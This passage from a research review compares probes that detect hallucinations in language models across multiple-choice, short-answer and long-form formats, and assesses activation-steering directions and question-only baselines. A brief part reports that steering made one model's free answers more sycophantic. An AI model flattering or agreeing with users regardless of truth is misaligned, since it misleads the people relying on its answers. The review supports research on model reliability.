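On MMLU, these probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself, so retention was generally above 1. The simple statements may have provided cleaner labels. Llama can probably identify the country Paris is in, so its hidden state contains information that corresponds to the label "true", but many MMLU questions require facts it hasn't learned. The high retention may therefore be due more to weak MMLU probes than to a strong shared signal.

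On TriviaQA, the researchers also used one probe as a filter. It accepted 80.3% of the sampled answers, and 64.1% of those were right, compared with 55.3% of all sampled answers. These figures imply that it kept about 93% of the right answers and rejected about 35% of the wrong ones. A probe trained on statements thus helped with free answers, but at this threshold it let most errors through.

The model's own errors may be harder to detect than errors chosen by a researcher, because a sampled wrong answer is one to which the model assigned a high probability. A researcher's list of false statements can include "Paris is in Japan", which no capable model would write. A given answer after a given prompt produces the same hidden state whether the model wrote it or read it, so any difference in difficulty comes from the answers themselves. The test also covers only short answers, and Bao and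 colleagues leave longer ones to future work.

### Comparing the options in a list

A detector can also compare the options within a question. In Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, the method starts from a direction called the item contrast:

w = average over questions of [x(right option) − average x(wrong options)],

where x is the hidden state at the last token of an option. For a new question, each option gets the score x · w, and the method picks the highest. If every question has the same number of options, w is simply the average for right options minus the average for wrong ones, as in the recipe for a truth direction. The difference lies in how Dingeto uses it. Whatever all the options share, such as the subject of the question, adds the same amount to each score and cancels out when the method compares them.

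Across eight models, the method picked the right one of four options with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. On questions the models could not answer, its accuracy was 0.28 to 0.40, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. The prompt had told the models to answer incorrectly, so the method could not succeed by reading off the letter the model was about to give. In Gemma 2 9B, ten labeled questions were enough for an accuracy of 0.82.

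Picking the best option is easier than recognising a wrong answer that arrives alone, as two invented questions show:

| Question | Score of right option | Scores of wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5, 4, 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 0, 0 |

The method picks the right option in both questions. But a detector of free answers has to judge each answer by its own score, and the right option in question 2 scores below all three wrong options in question 1. Pooling the two questions gives twelve pairs of one right and one wrong option. The right option scores higher in only nine of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

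Dingeto's extension to free answers still compares candidate answers. Gemma 2 9B produced several answers to each TriviaQA question, and the method placed each one after the question in a short template and scored it. The method picked a correct answer 71% of the time, compared with 42% by chance. Corrected for guessing, this is (0.71 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42), or 0.50, compared with 0.60 to 0.83 for the multiple-choice results.

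This turns recall back into recognition, because the model first generates candidates and the method then chooses among them. The test also included only questions for which the model had produced at least one right and one wrong answer. That would exclude a question about Odalys Ferrenbach, since every birthplace the model could give her is wrong, and any real question on which the model always makes the same mistake. Dingeto also does not report taking the free-answer direction from the multiple-choice items, so the 0.71 is evidence that a similar method works in both formats, but not that the same direction does.

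### Moving between kinds of benchmark question

*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison that does apply the same probes across formats. It uses three short-answer datasets, two yes/no datasets and two multiple-choice datasets. The researchers trained a linear probe on each of 19 summaries of a model's internal activity. The table gives the average AUROC for four of these summaries in Qwen3-8B when the researchers tested a probe on another dataset with the same answer format or a different one.

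| What the probe reads | New dataset, same format | New dataset, different format | Share of advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer hidden state at the last token | 0.792 | 0.603 | 35% |
| Hidden states averaged over tokens and layers | 0.797 | 0.640 | 47% |
| Lookback ratio | 0.821 | 0.547 | 15% |
| Internal variance | 0.760 | 0.746 | 94% |

The last column is the advantage over guessing in the third column divided by the advantage in the second. It resembles retention, except that the comparison probe was also trained on another dataset. By this measure, the probe on the last hidden state lost about two-thirds of its advantage when the format changed.

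The lookback ratio compares, for each attention head, the model's attention to the prompt with its attention to the text it has already written. It was the best of the four within a format and the worst across formats, perhaps because its value depends on the lengths of the answer and the prompt. When a model writes its first token, it has no earlier text of its own to attend to, so the ratio is 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. Very short answers therefore give different values from longer ones. A probe that learned what counts as a high ratio for trivia could easily misclassify a lettered answer.

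Internal variance is much simpler. It consists of three numbers, two of which measure how much the hidden states differ from layer to layer. For the first of these, the researchers average each layer's hidden states over the answer, scale each average to length 1, and compute

circular variance = 1 − (length of the mean of the scaled averages).

If all the layers point the same way, the mean has length 1 and the variance is 0. With two layers pointing along (1, 0) and (0, 1), the mean is (0.5, 0.5), whose length is about 0.71, so the variance is 0.29. The third number is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. A probe that uses only three numbers has little room to learn details specific to one dataset. More complex probes can learn more of these details, and they generally transferred worse.

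Simple detectors don't always transfer, though. When Srey and colleagues' probes used only one measure of variation between layers, those trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same test answers in nearly opposite orders. More variation was associated with errors in one dataset and with correct answers in another.

These tests also varied more than the answer format. One yes/no set supplies a passage to read and the other requires several steps of reasoning, while the trivia questions test stored facts. The averages combine every direction of transfer, including from yes/no questions to multiple choice and from short answers to yes/no questions. They show that the usual hidden-state probe is fragile, but they don't isolate the effect of moving from choosing an answer to producing one.

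The style of the answer can affect how well probes work, even when the questions stay the same. On the two multiple-choice sets, Srey and colleagues compared direct answers with answers that followed one sentence of reasoning or a longer explanation. They trained and tested probes within each style. The probes generally performed worst with one sentence of reasoning, although the models' accuracy did not fall. The researchers suggest that a single sentence adds stock phrases without much information about whether the answer is right.

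### From short answers to long texts

Researchers trained most earlier detectors, including those of Orgad and colleagues, on short factual questions because a single answer is easy to check. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) asked whether such training is enough for long texts. They had models write detailed answers to thousands of prompts, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to find the names, dates and citations in each answer and label each one as supported or not.

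The probe scores every token. A name or date receives the highest score among its tokens, because only part of it may be wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be only in the final digits.

The researchers trained one set of probes on Llama 3.1 8B using only TriviaQA answers and another using only long texts. On long texts, the short-answer probes scored about 0.10 AUROC lower than the long-text probes, no matter how many examples they were trained on. The gap was smaller on trivia, where the long-text probes came within 0.05 AUROC of the short-answer probes.

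A linear probe trained on both kinds of data scored 0.854 on long texts and 0.918 on trivia. If we use these scores in place of those from probes trained in each target setting, retention is about 0.72 from short to long and at least 0.88 from long to short. Long texts contain many separate facts, some much like trivia answers, so training on them may cover most of what a trivia detector needs. Short answers contain few or no invented details that build on earlier ones.

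This experiment changed the answer length and subject matter, but both formats were open-ended, with no list of options. The result therefore doesn't show whether a detector of wrong multiple-choice letters would do equally well.

Srey and colleagues came closer to that question by including multiple choice in the training data. They trained probes on about 7,000 answers pooled from their seven datasets. They then asked models for short biographies and used one language model to split the text into single claims and another to judge whether each was true. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of probes on 256 claims from the biographies.

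| Model | What the probe reads | Trained on biography claims | Trained on benchmark questions | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Last-layer hidden state | 0.782 | 0.549 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | Internal variance | 0.714 | 0.673 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Last-layer hidden state | 0.741 | 0.558 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Internal variance | 0.693 | 0.710 | 1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Last-layer hidden state | 0.661 | 0.551 | 0.32 |
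| Llama 3.1 8B | Internal variance | 0.774 | 0.775 | 1.00 |

The hidden-state probe kept between a sixth and a third of its advantage when the answer format changed. For Qwen3-8B, training on 256 labelled claims from biographies worked far better than training on 7,000 answers to benchmark questions. Internal variance transferred with almost no loss, but in two of the models it started with a smaller advantage. Its retention for Qwen3-8B would be 0.61 instead of 0.81 if measured against the best hidden-state probe.

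Much of the performance that survived the transfer may reflect ordinary uncertainty about the next word. Entropy, one of the three numbers in internal variance, needs no training, and by itself it scored 0.669 on the biographies in Qwen3-8B, 0.691 in Gemma and 0.756 in Llama. The transferred probes scored only 0.004 to 0.02 higher, so they provide little evidence that a distinctive internal sign of error carries over from benchmark questions to biographies.

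The results were similar on eight other sets of prompts, including a second set of biographies and sets about artworks, books and cities. In Qwen3-8B, the transferred hidden-state probe averaged 0.577, internal variance 0.681 and plain entropy 0.682. In Gemma, plain entropy scored higher than transferred internal variance, at 0.606 compared with 0.591.

The performance of hidden-state probes dropped much more in Srey and colleagues' experiment than in Obeso and colleagues', possibly because the training data differed. Obeso and colleagues' short-answer training data consisted entirely of factual answers that the model had written, and their probes read the tokens of the name or date itself. Srey and colleagues' data also included lettered choices and yes/no verdicts, whose last token may carry little information about a fact. The two studies also used different layers, models and numbers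 of examples, and no experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so the lettered choices are only one possible cause.

### Changing the subject or the task

If detectors also fail when only the subject changes, their failure across formats may have little to do with format. Within multiple choice, changing the subject can leave accuracy almost unchanged. Dingeto fitted a direction on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and used it to pick answers to general exam questions from MMLU. Accuracy was 0.815, compared with 0.825 for a direction fitted on MMLU. Subtracting chance accuracy of 0.25 from both gives the equivalent of retention, 0.565/0.575, or 0.98.

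Results for long texts conflict. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.854 on the general prompts it was trained on and 0.856 on medical prompts it was not. It also scored 0.845 at telling right from wrong solutions to mathematics problems, although its training labels covered names, dates and similar details. Without a comparison probe trained on medicine or mathematics, these scores show that the probe transfers usefully but not how much performance it loses.

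Srey and colleagues' biography probe was far less robust. In Qwen3-8B, its AUROC fell from 0.782 on the original set of biographies to an average of 0.620 on the eight other sets. The change of subject can't fully explain the drop, because the probe scored only 0.647 on a second set of biographies, which used a nearly identical prompt. The judging model had reference evidence for the first set but none for the others, and it accepted 33% of Qwen's claims in the first set and 67% in the second. The probe may therefore have been tested against a different standard of correctness from the one it was trained on.

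The range of the training data could also explain the difference. Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000 answers from five models and many subjects, while the biography probe was trained on 256 claims. A probe trained on a narrow set can succeed by learning patterns specific to that set.

In an early study, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained probes on Llama 2 13B while it summarised news, continued conversations using a supplied fact and described restaurants from a list of attributes. The probes reliably detected unsupported statements in the task they were trained on but transferred poorly to the other two. All three tasks are open-ended, so these failures don't involve a switch from choosing an answer to writing one.

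CH-Wang and colleagues also found poor transfer from errors that people had constructed to errors that the model made itself. The same problem may affect training on true and false statements, which are also constructed. But the two kinds of data also differed in who wrote the text. For the conversations and restaurant descriptions, the researchers kept a reference reply and changed the supplied information until the reply no longer matched it, so the probe trained on text that the model had not written. They also counted a true statement as a hallucination if the source didn't support it, so their results may not apply to facts recalled from training.

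Probes built from hallucination neurons show a similar loss. They transferred between question sets in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, but between domains the AUROC of such detectors falls from 0.783 to 0.563. Retention is

(0.563 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) = 0.063 / 0.283 = 0.22.

That is about as low as the hidden-state probes' retention on biographies, and here the domain changed. Low retention between formats is therefore weak evidence that the format caused the drop, unless the researchers also keep the subject the same.

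### From one model to another

Some detectors work on text from a different model. Obeso and colleagues ran each of five models over the others' answers and applied the probe built for the model doing the reading. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of that for the model's own answers. They used these probes with small trained adjustments to the model, which improve detection but can also change what the model writes. Probes attached to larger models did better on text from all the models, perhaps because larger models store more facts.

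Srey and colleagues had the smaller Qwen3-4B read claims written by Qwen3-8B. Across the eight other sets of prompts, an internal-variance probe trained on benchmark questions averaged 0.687 when it used Qwen3-4B's activity and 0.681 when it used Qwen3-8B's own. With Gemma 3 12B as the reader, it averaged 0.643. Detectors of this kind may respond to claims that are implausible given what any broadly trained model has learned, rather than to something that happens only in the model that invents them. These results don't show how much of this a detector could get from the visible text alone.

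### The test that is missing

None of these studies reports a probe trained only on multiple choice and tested on long free text. Srey and colleagues trained separate internal-variance probes on multiple choice, yes/no questions and short answers, but for biographies they report only the score of the three probes combined. In Qwen3-8B, the combination scored 0.738, better than the 0.673 of a single probe trained on the pooled data. It is unclear how much the multiple-choice probe contributed, if at all.

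A clean test would ask a model about the same facts in every format. For example, it would ask about the birthplace of a real but obscure composer using a multiple-choice question, a true/false statement, a short-answer question and a request for a biography likely to mention it. Researchers would train one probe on each format, with the same number of examples, and test each probe on all four. They would test on composers that were not in the training data, so that a probe could not succeed by remembering names.

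Such a test would need several controls to show that the format caused any loss:

- Each probe should read a comparable token. A letter, the word "true" and the end of "Ghent" carry different information even when the underlying fact is the same.
- The multiple-choice items should appear several times with the options in different orders. This would help to separate lucky guesses from knowledge and prevent a probe from learning which letters the model overuses.
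- The same grader should judge the short answers and the biographies, with access to the same evidence.
- Plain entropy should serve as a baseline in every format, since it transfers without any training.

Researchers should also test transfer from long text back to benchmark questions, which Srey and colleagues did not study. The results for short and long answers suggest that long-text probes might detect wrong multiple-choice answers better than multiple-choice probes detect invented claims. If so, developers could get one detector for both by collecting labels for long text, which are harder to produce.

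### Reliability without a change of format

Even a detector trained on long texts makes many mistakes. Obeso and colleagues' best probes caught about 70% of unsupported names, dates and other details at a threshold where they also wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones. If a biography contained 100 such details and 20 were invented, a probe with those rates would catch 14 invented details, miss six and wrongly flag eight correct ones. More than a third of the 22 details it flagged would be correct.

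Errors in the labels also limit these scores. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with Claude on 84% of them. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system detected 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

Obeso and colleagues also used their detector to stop a model mid-answer. On a set of hard factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. The system replaced an answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token's score passed a threshold, which raised accuracy on the questions the model still answered. But reducing false answers meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct ones, and the researchers consider the method too unreliable for production use.

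## Do directions taken from multiple-choice items change free answers?

Steering changes a model's hidden states, which detectors only read, so researchers can see whether the text changes too. If adding a direction taken from multiple-choice items makes a model invent more in its free answers, and subtracting it makes the model invent less, the two kinds of error probably have something in common.

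The first well-known test found that directions taken from multiple-choice items had a small effect on free answers. Two studies from 2026 have conflicting results on whether this effect holds up. One of them also found that a direction can push a model towards an option's letter instead of its meaning.

### From option letters to a direction

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their directions from questions with two options, one of which shows the behaviour of interest. "Activation" here means the numbers in a hidden state. The method has four steps:

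1. Make two copies of each question, one ending in the letter of the option that shows the behaviour and the other ending in the letter of the opposite option.
2. Run the model on both copies and record the hidden state at the letter, at one chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second hidden state from the first, and average the differences over all the questions.
4. While the model answers a new question, add this average, multiplied by a strength α, to the hidden state of every token after the user's prompt.

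In symbols,

v = average over questions of [h(question, matching letter) − h(question, opposite letter)].

In one of the 1,000 hallucination items, the question is whether the Marauder's Map, a magical map in the Harry Potter books, played a part in America's entry into the First World War. Option A is that the map is fictional and played no part, and option B is that it influenced the decision. For this item, the method subtracts the hidden state at "A" from the one at "B". Other items have questions that presuppose the falsehood, such as what evidence supports the map's influence.

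The model's hidden state at a single answer letter can represent a behaviour because it draws on the whole question before it. When Panickssery and colleagues let the model continue after a letter, it typically defended that option.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a reason for using the average. Let d be the difference for one question and m the average difference. For any direction v,

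average of |d − v|² = |m − v|² + average of |d − m|².

The last term doesn't depend on v, so the total is smallest when v = m. By this measure, no other fixed shift brings the "opposite" hidden states closer to their "matching" partners. But the result concerns only distances between hidden states, so it doesn't guarantee that the shift changes what the model writes.

The average can also contain information about the letters themselves. Suppose each difference is the sum of a part for meaning, M, and a part for having written A instead of B, L. The second part changes sign when the matching option is B. If the matching option is A in a share p of the questions, then

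v = M + (2p − 1)L.

The letter part cancels when p = 1/2 and remains in full when p = 1. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) note in *Sweep Less, Steer More* that the hallucination items balance the two letters.

### The original result

Panickssery and colleagues tested the direction on 50 new questions, with and without answer options, using the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. GPT-4 scored the free answers from 0 (accurate) to 10 (completely made up).

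| | Steered away (α = −1) | No steering | Steered towards (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the hallucinating option | 39% | 81% | 90% |
| Score of free answers | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |

Both measures moved in the intended direction, though scores for the free answers changed by less than one point out of ten. With a multiplier of 2, individual answers could change markedly. One question, based on the false premise that Mexicans make tacos from the pages of old books, was about the traditional filling. The model described shredded meat with onion, garlic and cilantro when steered towards hallucination, but rejected the premise when steered away from it.

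The same study also trained the model to choose particular letters, but the effect carried over to free answers less consistently. Training it to pick the hallucinating option raised the score of its free answers from 3.28 to 5.12. Training it to pick the accurate option cut the probability of the hallucinating one from 81% to 32%, but the free-answer score still rose, to 3.96. So a model can get much better at rejecting false options without hallucinating less in its free answers.

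### Two results from 2026

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied the published directions to two sizes of Llama 2. This made free answers more hallucinatory by 1.60 points out of 10 (95% interval 0.84 to 2.44). *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) built new directions from the same kind of items in four models. On a scale from 0 to 4, unsteered answers averaged 1.86, and answers steered in either direction averaged about 2.08. Steering away from hallucination therefore made the answers slightly worse.

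| | Gao and colleagues | Raj |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 2 7B and 13B | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B |
| Strength | Multipliers of −2 and 2 | Up to 2 either way, limited to protect other abilities |
| Prompts | The open questions from the original study | 24 fixed prompts |
| Longest answer | 100 tokens | 2,056 tokens, with a second try at 4,096 |
| Judges | Median of three language models, checked against people | One language model, not checked against people |

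Raj chose each strength by its effect on multiple-choice items, but considered only strengths that kept the loss in accuracy on each of three standard benchmarks within three percentage points, even by a cautious estimate.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Gao and colleagues' increase came almost entirely from the 13-billion-parameter model, which gained 2.72 points. The 7-billion-parameter model gained only 0.29, with an interval from −0.65 to 1.24. These two gains average about 1.5, slightly below the published 1.60. Raj tested no model above 8 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also found no clear effect on Llama 2 7B, the only model whose free answers both studies tested.

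Steering towards hallucination raised the score by 0.22 in Raj's study, which is 5.5% of its scale. In the original study, it raised Llama 2 7B's score from 3.28 to 3.84, which is 5.6% of its scale. The comparison is rough because the judges used different instructions, but it suggests small models respond weakly. The studies conflict more clearly on steering away from hallucination, which lowered the score in the original study and raised it in Raj's.

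Raj's limits on strength could explain a weak effect, but they can't explain why steering either way raised the score. General damage to the model could, because a less accurate model would make more false statements whichever way it was steered. Across all the behaviours Raj studied, steering at these strengths lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by an average of 10 percentage points, even though it had passed the three protected benchmarks. Raj compared the directions with random ones of the same size only on multiple-choice items, where the random ones had almost no effect. The same comparison on free answers would help to show how much of the increase came from damage.

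Answer length may matter too. In 100 tokens, a model can do little more than accept or reject a false premise. A longer answer can reject the premise and then get other facts wrong, which would make the effect of steering harder to measure.

The choice of judge probably matters less. The separate estimates from Gao and colleagues' three judges ranged from 1.45 to 1.84, and the judges' combined hallucination scores correlated at 0.96 with human scores. Raj's single judge could have been less reliable. Raj also excluded five Llama 3.1 prompts because the model never stopped writing when steered towards hallucination. If those answers were the most affected, excluding them would understate the effect.

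Neither study varied these factors one at a time, but Raj did separate a change of subject from a change of format. The same directions, at the same strengths, shifted the models' choices on 150 two-option questions about common misconceptions. The shift was as intended in seven of eight cases, and all seven were statistically significant. The directions therefore carried over to new subject matter when the model chose between options, but had no consistent effect when it had to write the answer.

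The size of steering's effect on multiple-choice answers is also a poor guide to its effect on free answers. In Gao and colleagues' tests, steering towards refusal strongly increased the choice of refusing options but not refusals in free answers. For sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, steering slightly reduced the choice of agreeable options but made free answers 1.11 points more agreeable.

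### Letters or meaning?

A direction can change a model's choices without affecting the judgement behind them. Models seem to pick an option first and attach its letter later, so applying the direction at a late layer might only make one letter more likely. Gao and colleagues tested this by relabelling the options in a task where a model had to classify descriptions of behaviour in a social setting as taboo, normal or expected. In the prompts that supplied the direction, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected.

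Take a direction that points from taboo to expected, and suppose that A now means expected, B taboo and C normal. If the direction follows meaning, it should raise A relative to B. If it follows the old letters, it should raise C relative to A. Gao and colleagues measured both effects:

meaning effect = change in [score of A − score of B]

letter effect = change in [score of C − score of A],

where each score is the logarithm of the letter's probability. Averaged over four models and the three possible pairs of categories, this relabelling gave a letter effect of 3.00 and a meaning effect of −0.33. A letter effect of 3.00 multiplies the odds of the old target letter by about 20. Across all five possible relabellings, letter effects ranged from 3.00 to 4.13 and meaning effects from −0.97 to 2.18.

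The researchers then looked for the part of the direction responsible. For a set of sample prompts, they worked out which small changes to the hidden state would most raise one letter's score over another's. Between 4 and 16 directions, depending on the model, captured most of these changes. The steering direction splits into a part made from those directions and a remainder at right angles to it:

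|v|² = |letter-sensitive part|² + |remainder|².

The letter-sensitive part had 15.4% of the squared length (about 39% of the length) but kept 96.3% of the letter effect. The remainder, with 84.6% of the squared length, kept 1.0% of the effect.

The first part contains, by design, whatever most easily changes the letters, so its large share was expected. The remainder also had little effect on meaning, which is more informative. It shifted the probabilities towards the correct meaning by 0.006, compared with 0.018 for the whole direction, so removing the letter-sensitive part did not reveal a strong effect towards the intended judgement.

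These results come from questions about social norms, and they vary between question sets. A second set, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, gave similar averages, but in Qwen2.5 the effect followed the meaning of the answers. On a third set, which asked whether actions were good or bad, the average effect followed meaning under every relabelling.

The published hallucination direction probably has less of this problem because its items balance the letters, whereas the social-norm prompts always paired the same letter with the same category (p = 1 in the earlier formula). When Gao and colleagues swapped the letters in the hallucination and refusal questions, the directions kept 94–110% of their effect on the choice of meaning. Averaging social-norm directions over all six labellings reduced the advantage of letters over meaning in all four models, and reversed it on average.

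The choice of layer may also help. In the social-norm tests, meaning had a slight advantage over letters halfway through the models, but letters dominated in later layers. Panickssery and colleagues steered the smaller Llama 2 most effectively at layer 13 of 32, before the halfway point.

Making A and B the target option equally often doesn't remove every effect of format. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested directions from 40 sets of questions balanced this way. Some directions still worked better when the target option was A, and others when it was B. In several sets, steering moved nearly half of the questions the wrong way. An average shift can therefore hide opposite shifts on many individual questions.

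### Directions taken from free answers

Hundia and colleagues' results suggest that hallucination is not hard to steer in small models, so a weak effect on free answers probably has another explanation. They had models answer each question twice, once with instructions to be confident even when inventing facts and once with instructions to stick to verified facts. They then removed the instructions, averaged the hidden states over each answer and subtracted one average from the other to get steering directions. On a scale from 0 to 1, steering with these directions raised the hallucination score from 0.28 to 0.96 in Gemma 2 9B, from 0.26 to 0.98 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.15 to 0.81 in Qwen3.5 9B.

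Raj also tested Llama 3.1 8B, so the free answers of at least one of Raj's models can change a great deal with suitable steering. But the two studies differ in more than the source of the direction. Hundia and colleagues allowed multipliers of up to 10 and set no limit on damage to other abilities, though they required more than 28 of 32 answers to be reasonably fluent because a judge may score garbled text as hallucination. Their direction might also represent the instruction to sound confident and make things up, which may not resemble what happens when a model lacks a fact and invents an answer without being told to.

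The same study compared using a direction to detect a behaviour with using it to steer the model. After steering, the researchers checked whether each answer's hidden state fell on the hallucinating side of the midpoint between the two classes. For multiple-choice hallucination items, this agreed almost perfectly with the option the model had chosen. For free answers, using directions built from free answers, agreement varied widely between models and behaviours. A direction that steers free text strongly can therefore detect invented answers unreliably.

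### What a successful push says about causes

The increase in Llama 2 13B is evidence that its direction contains more than a preference for a letter, because free answers have no option letters. It also shows that adding the direction can make the model invent more answers, but not that the model's ordinary inventions arise in the same way or that wrong choices and invented answers share a cause.

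As in the earlier example of history and chemistry statements, one direction can combine two signals. If one signal affected only which option the model picks and the other only what it writes freely, steering along their combination would change both behaviours. To check for this, researchers could split the hallucination direction as Gao and colleagues split the social-norm direction, and test each part in both formats. If the part that changed the choice of meaning also changed free answers, and removing it weakened both effects, the case for a shared cause would be much stronger.

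The strength of the steering also matters. Steering the features for known names changes both yes/no replies and refusals, but those features had little effect when Che and Li set them to values that occur naturally. A similar test here would copy the value along the hallucination direction from a question the model gets wrong into one it gets right. If the model then chose a false option in the multiple-choice format and invented an answer in the free format, the direction would plausibly be part of how the model ordinarily confabulates.

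The questions also limit what kind of confabulation the direction can represent. Most of the published examples contrast accepting an absurd premise with rejecting it, so the direction may partly represent a willingness to go along with the user. That willingness could affect how a model answers a question with a false premise, such as one about the operas of Odalys Ferrenbach, who never existed. It is probably less relevant to a question about the birthplace of a real but obscure composer, where the premise is true and the model doesn't know the town.

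## Do internal signals add anything to the visible question and answer?

A detector that works on both multiple-choice and free answers may not be detecting anything about the model's own state. A question about an obscure composer's birthplace is hard in any format, and the hidden states contain information about the question. A probe that has only learned to recognise hard questions will therefore rank errors above correct answers fairly well in both formats. The text of the answer can also reveal an error, for instance by breaking off halfway.

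To rule this out, researchers have to compare the probe with a detector that is given the same question and answer but no hidden states. In most such comparisons, the hidden states improve detection, but by much less than you would expect from the probe's AUROC alone.

### How difficulty alone can transfer

The following numbers are invented. A model answers the same 100 questions in two formats. Half are about famous composers and half about obscure ones.

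| Composers | Right in multiple choice | Right in free answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 famous | 45 | 40 |
| 50 obscure | 20 | 5 |

A crude detector scores every question about an obscure composer 1 and every other question 0. In multiple choice, 35 answers are wrong and 65 are right, which makes 2,275 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The detector orders 30 × 45 = 1,350 of these pairs correctly and ties on 825. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is (1,350 + 412.5)/2,275, or 0.77. On free answers, its AUROC is 0.85.

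The detector does even better in the new format, although it uses no information from inside the model. Among the obscure composers alone, its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives them all the same score.

### Predicting errors from the question

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well such a detector does on real questions. A text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, too small to store many facts, turned each question into a list of numbers. A classifier used these numbers to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

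Some of this success came from differences between subjects. When the researchers trained and tested on different subjects in ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the question-only detector's score fell from 0.83 to 0.58. The score of a probe on Llama's hidden states also fell, from 0.89 to 0.70, so the original test had overstated the probe's performance. But the probe's lead over the question-only detector grew from 0.06 to 0.13, which means the original test had also understated how much the hidden states contributed.

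Incomplete answer keys give a classifier another shortcut. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the correct answer "mathematics" is counted as a hallucination. The classifier can then do well by learning which kinds of question have incomplete keys.

A detector can also use the type of task as a shortcut. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined a benchmark that combines question answering, summaries and texts written from structured data. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the texts written from data and in about half of the other responses. A rule that flagged every text written from data had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73–0.75 for a leading detector based on internal activity. When the three tasks were scored separately, one version of that detector had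 AUROCs of 0.40, 0.58 and 0.64. Pooling multiple-choice answers with biographies would create the same problem, because a detector could succeed by recognising which format has more errors.

Kazei compared probes with the best of four classifiers that had no access to hidden states. These classifiers used the question's words, simple features such as its length, its subject, and a label for its intended difficulty. The probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier at predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly across all questions, but 2.5 points less accurate on obscure ones. It led by 7.4 points at telling refusals from wrong answers.

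The signal can be much stronger in other models. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the probe's lead in predicting correct answers was about 25 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. Size does not explain the difference, since the lead was only 6 points for the larger Qwen3-4B. Kazei suggests that training may explain it, because Meta taught Llama 3 to refuse questions that it had answered confidently and wrongly. About 83% of Llama's lead remained when Kazei excluded refusals from the test, so the probe wasn't just detecting them.

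### Adding hidden states to a strong baseline

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, studied both answer formats, using cybersecurity questions. In the open-ended task, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B read the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to supply its catalogue identifier. In the other task, they chose among four options. The baseline combined five blocks of information that require no hidden states:

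| Block | Open-ended recall | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer identity | Identifiers in the response | Chosen letter |
| Surface form | Length, layout, number and position of identifiers | Lengths of options and words they share |
| Text | Full response | Text of the chosen option |
| Generation signals | Token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, stated confidence | Scores of the four letters, agreement between repeated answers |
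| Prompt | Prompt text and type of task | Question and all options |

The researchers trained a classifier on each block and another classifier to combine the five scores. They then added a hidden-state probe's score as a sixth input and computed

gain = AUROC(five blocks + hidden states) − AUROC(five blocks).

| Model and task | Hidden states alone | Five blocks | Five blocks + hidden states | Gain |
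|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open-ended | 0.9438 | 0.9889 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, open-ended | 0.9148 | 0.9712 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8292 | 0.8198 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7916 | 0.7465 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper's headline figures are about 0.004 for open-ended recall and 0.039 for multiple choice. The multiple-choice figure is Llama's gain after the researchers added the model's full response to the baseline. Llama usually explained its choice, and the explanation contained clues that the option's text did not. Qwen mostly replied with a single letter, so the same change barely affected its gain (0.028).

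The hidden states were better at detecting errors in open-ended recall than in multiple choice, yet they added much less there. The reason is a ceiling. Qwen's baseline of 0.9889 left only 0.0111 for any additional signal to gain. One way to allow for this is to compute

share of remaining gap = gain / (1 − baseline AUROC).

The share is 14% for both models in open-ended recall, compared with 16% for Qwen and 17% for Llama in multiple choice when Llama's baseline includes its full response. Qwen's raw gains on the two tasks differ by a factor of 18, but the shares are nearly equal, so the small gain in open-ended recall is poor evidence that hidden states matter less when a model writes freely.

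The open-ended baseline was so strong because of how Li and colleagues labelled errors. They marked a response wrong if it contained an identifier that did not exist. A real identifier for the wrong technique counted as right, so the labels covered only one kind of confabulation. A classifier given only the identifiers reached an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen, perhaps because many identifiers appeared in both the training and test data and it could memorise which ones were real.

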